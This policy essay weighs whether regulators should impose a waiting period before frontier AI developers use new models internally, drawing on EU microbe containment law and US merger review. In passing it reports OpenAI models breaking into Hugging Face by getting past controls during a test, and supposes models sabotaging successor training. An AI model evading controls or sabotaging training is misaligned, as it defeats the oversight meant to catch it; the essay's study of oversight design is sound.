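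METR's work gives a rough idea of the staff a regulator would need. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to work on one question at one company. Repeating that every quarter at five developers would take around 550 person-weeks a year, or about twelve full-time specialists. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September. Later rounds should be quicker, but a full inspection would cover more than one question.

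The specialists are also hard to keep. One of the Carnegie study's writers went to work for California, but another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

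## Should deployment wait for the regulator?

Neither California nor New York makes a developer hold back a new model while officials review the notice, so even a careful review may finish too late. By contrast, European laboratories need written consent before they start riskier work with genetically modified microbes, and American companies must normally wait 30 days before they complete a large merger. Both systems let most projects go ahead without a long investigation. A short wait before the riskiest internal uses of AI could work similarly, but only if the authority has enough staff to review notices in that time.

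### Four ways to time a notice

| Design | When the developer may start | What the authority gets | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Whenever it likes | A record, and a chance to influence later decisions | Writing the report |
| Notice at the time | As soon as it sends the notice | Early warning, while few staff are using the model | Having the report ready at launch |
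| Notice with a standstill | When the period ends | Time to examine the plan before anything happens | A delay of known length |
| Prior consent | When the authority agrees | The final say | A delay of uncertain length, and perhaps a refusal |

A standstill does not have to include a veto. European authorities can't forbid collective redundancies, for example, but they can use the 30-day wait to arrange help. An AI regulator would need at least the power to ask questions and extend the wait, because it could do little else with the time.

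Waiting makes most sense where harm is hard to undo. French judges could suspend workplace AI tools because an employer can switch software off. A developer can switch off its own model too, but if the model has spent two weeks writing training code, any faults it introduced may already be in its successor.

### Microbes that stay in the laboratory

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates "contained use", meaning work with genetically modified microbes behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It is a good comparison for internal use of AI, because the microbes are not put on sale and the main danger is that they escape. The laboratory assesses the risk and puts the work in one of four classes. If it is unsure which class applies, it must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones.

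| Class of work | First time at a site | Later work at that site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible risk) | Notify the authority about the premises, then start | Start without notice, but keep the risk assessment on file |
| 2 (low risk) | Notify and wait 45 days; silence means the work may start | Notify and start at once |
| 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk) | Wait for written consent, due within 90 days | Wait for written consent, due within 45 days |

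The shorter periods apply only if the site has already met the requirements for work of that class or a higher one. The authority can ask for more information, which pauses the waiting period until the laboratory answers. It can also set conditions or suspend work that has already begun. A laboratory must report any change that could significantly affect the risk.

Laboratories can ask for confidentiality, but not for the location of the work, its class, the containment measures or the assessment of harmful effects. California, by contrast, keeps a developer's entire internal-use summary from the public.

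The evidence on how well this works comes mostly from national governments' reports on themselves. In the European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2016), all but a few countries said they had met the deadlines between 2009 and 2014. Delays mostly came from requests for information, unclear submission requirements and the need to consult several bodies. The Commission's 2026 report of the same title, which covers 2022 to 2024, shows no obvious improvement. Nine countries described difficulties such as late decisions caused by understaffing, and inspectors in some countries found laboratories that had started work without notifying anyone.

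Neither report gives the number of refusals, so readers can't tell how often the authorities used the waiting period to stop something. No country reported an accident in the later period, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the waiting helped, because containment and inspections may have prevented accidents instead. Only a "significant" release counts as an accident, and in most cases the authorities rely on biosafety officers to judge what is significant.

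### Mergers and the 30-day wait

Until 1976, American companies could merge before the government had properly examined the deal. Even if the government later proved in court that a merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to break up the combined company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act therefore required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large deals in advance.

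The companies normally wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a direct cash offer to shareholders) or a bankruptcy sale. If an agency wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. After that they may go ahead unless the agency acts, and it must persuade a court to block the deal.

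The agencies look closely at only a small share of deals. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* records 2,006 notified transactions, including 1,944 in which the agencies could have issued second requests. They opened an initial investigation into about 10 percent of those 1,944 and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1 percent. They took action against 18 mergers that year, including two that did not require notification. Only five of the 18 led to a contested lawsuit at the outset. In the others, the companies abandoned the deal, restructured it or agreed to conditions.

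The waiting period is useful even if the agencies rarely intervene. It gives them time to find the few deals that matter, and some companies probably never propose a merger that they expect the agencies to oppose. But the low rate of intervention may also reflect how many staff the agencies have. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of notified deals rose from 1,637 to 3,520, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or the agencies may have been too busy to examine more of them.

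Harmless deals can be delayed as well. Companies may ask the agencies to end the wait early, and in 2016 the agencies granted 80 percent of those requests. From 2022 to 2024 they granted eight of nearly 3,000, and in 2025 they granted 29 percent. A law on internal AI use should therefore make the wait end automatically on a set date, at least for uses of moderate risk.

An AI regulator would also find it harder to detect violations than the FTC does with mergers. The FTC learns of unreported deals from news reports, competitors, customers and suppliers, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer would know that it had started using a new model early. The penalty for starting early would therefore have to be high enough to make up for the lower chance of getting caught. Companies that break the merger rules face penalties of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. Three oil companies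 agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over parts of the target's business before the waiting period ended.

### What a wait could look like for internal use

An AI regulator could borrow from the microbe rules the idea of reviewing the place before the organism. It could first examine the systems in which a developer runs its unreleased models, including how the developer isolates the models, who can grant them permissions and how it monitors their actions. Once the regulator had accepted these systems, the developer could start using a new model there for low-risk work as soon as it sent a notice. The developer would wait, say, 14 days before first letting the model change training code or start training runs by itself. It would need the regulator's consent for a short list of the most dangerous uses, such as giving a model access to its successor's training after the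 model had shown signs of sabotage in tests.

AI models differ from laboratory microbes in that a new model may be better than the last one at getting past the same controls. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had got past controls of this kind. A set-up that was adequate for one model should therefore need another review when a much more capable model arrives.

In two weeks, an examiner could read the test results, rerun a few tests, confirm that the monitoring works and compare the permissions the developer wants for the model with those it needs. Two weeks is too short for harder questions. METR needed three weeks to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring and eleven for its study of the company's research. A regulator should do that kind of work between launches, when it wouldn't delay a deployment.

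Some uses would be too urgent to wait for the regulator. If an attacker is inside a developer's network and the new model is the quickest way to find the breach, the developer should be able to use it at once. The developer could notify the regulator the same day and limit the model to that task until the normal waiting period ends. Routine software patching is a harder case, because a developer could describe much ordinary programming as urgent security work.

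Safety testing also needs an exemption, since the regulator cannot assess a model that nobody has tested. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the exemption should cover only tests inside a set-up that the regulator has already reviewed, and the developer should notify the regulator before testing starts.

### The waits that companies have chosen

Frontier developers have begun to impose waits and reviews on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable). Staff can apparently use the model for other purposes in the meantime. If they do, the company could learn how the model behaves in real work before using it to develop its successors. Such a wait would have usefully supplemented the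 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI relies on a review instead of a fixed waiting period. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that the company had introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for its Astra model. In November, OpenAI's statement on managing frontier risk set out a wider process that requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and on to release. A review is better than a pause during which nobody examines the model. But a company under pressure can rush a review more easily than it can shorten a two-week pause, so it would make sense to combine the two.

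Neither arrangement lets a public authority extend the wait, and each company can change its own rules. Still, the arrangements make it harder for the industry to argue that any wait before internal use is impractical.

### If the regulator misses the deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal system in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

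The proposal would have outside assessors certified by CAISI examine "highly capable internal deployments" periodically, but it does not require an evaluation before internal use. A model could therefore work on its successor for months before an assessor examined it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's July statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which favours preventing harm over relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

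In the most detailed published critique of the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, because they automatically get permission if CAISI misses its deadline. She suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it falls behind. She accepts that OpenAI's design has the merit of not putting a single government censor between a company and its product.

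Her objection is even stronger for internal use, because there would be no outside users to catch a fault that CAISI had missed.

An extension could help an office review notices that arrive together. Suppose an office can carry out two 14-day reviews at a time, or about 52 a year, and five developers each send it ten notices a year. The office could handle the year's total, but if four notices arrive on the same day, automatic permission lets two of the models through unexamined. With one 14-day extension, the office could review all four, and the last two developers would wait 28 days. If notices kept arriving faster than the office could review them, the extension would only postpone the problem, and the office would have to hire people or review fewer cases.

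Under European Union law on microbes, low-risk work can start if the regulator does not respond, but work of moderate or high risk must wait for consent. The same split would suit internal use of AI. Developers waiting for consent would also need a way to force a decision, perhaps by going to court, so that an understaffed regulator could not hold up their research indefinitely.

### Is the delay worth it?

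Developers' main objection is likely to be competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay to training Anthropic's next model "very substantial". A wait before internal use sets a company back by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes them 20 percent faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old one would have taken 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so the company loses about 2.3 days. With a 45-day wait, it would lose 7.5 days.

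Developers lose more by waiting when the new model is a bigger improvement. If it doubled the researchers' speed, a 14-day wait would set their work back seven days. Developers would therefore resist waiting most strongly when a model was much better than the last one, which is also when a review would be most valuable.

A rule that covered every American frontier developer would not put any of them far behind the others, but it would help foreign companies that didn't have to wait. That is a serious objection to a delay of several months, but a much weaker one to a delay of two or three days per model, particularly if the review also makes it harder for an intruder or a misbehaving model to steal the company's work.

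Smaller companies may fear that the rule would protect the largest ones. Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. Its motives are hard to judge from outside, though the 14-day wait does at least burden Anthropic before it burdens its rivals. Amodei also wants the law to set a speed limit, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among his five principles for legislation. Start-ups would be less affected if the wait applied only to the few developers at the frontier, as Lehane recommends for federal safety rules in general.

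Weak state capacity is a better argument for requiring notice alone. If an office as new and small as New York's had 14 days to object to each notice, it would probably let most deadlines pass, and the developer could then tell its staff and the public that the state had raised no concerns. Notice alone gives less false reassurance. It also gives companies less reason to hide what they are doing, since reporting a model does not delay its deployment.

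However, relying on notice alone means assuming that the authority can still do something useful after the model is in use. That is reasonable for a model that summarises documents or suggests code for a person to check. It is much less reasonable for one that can alter its successor's training, because an official who spots the danger on day ten may be too late to prevent harm. For those uses, a 14-day standstill seems worth the fairly small burden, even if the authority can examine only some of the notices at first. The blocking powers in the main federal bills would help here only if the government learned of a model before its internal use began.
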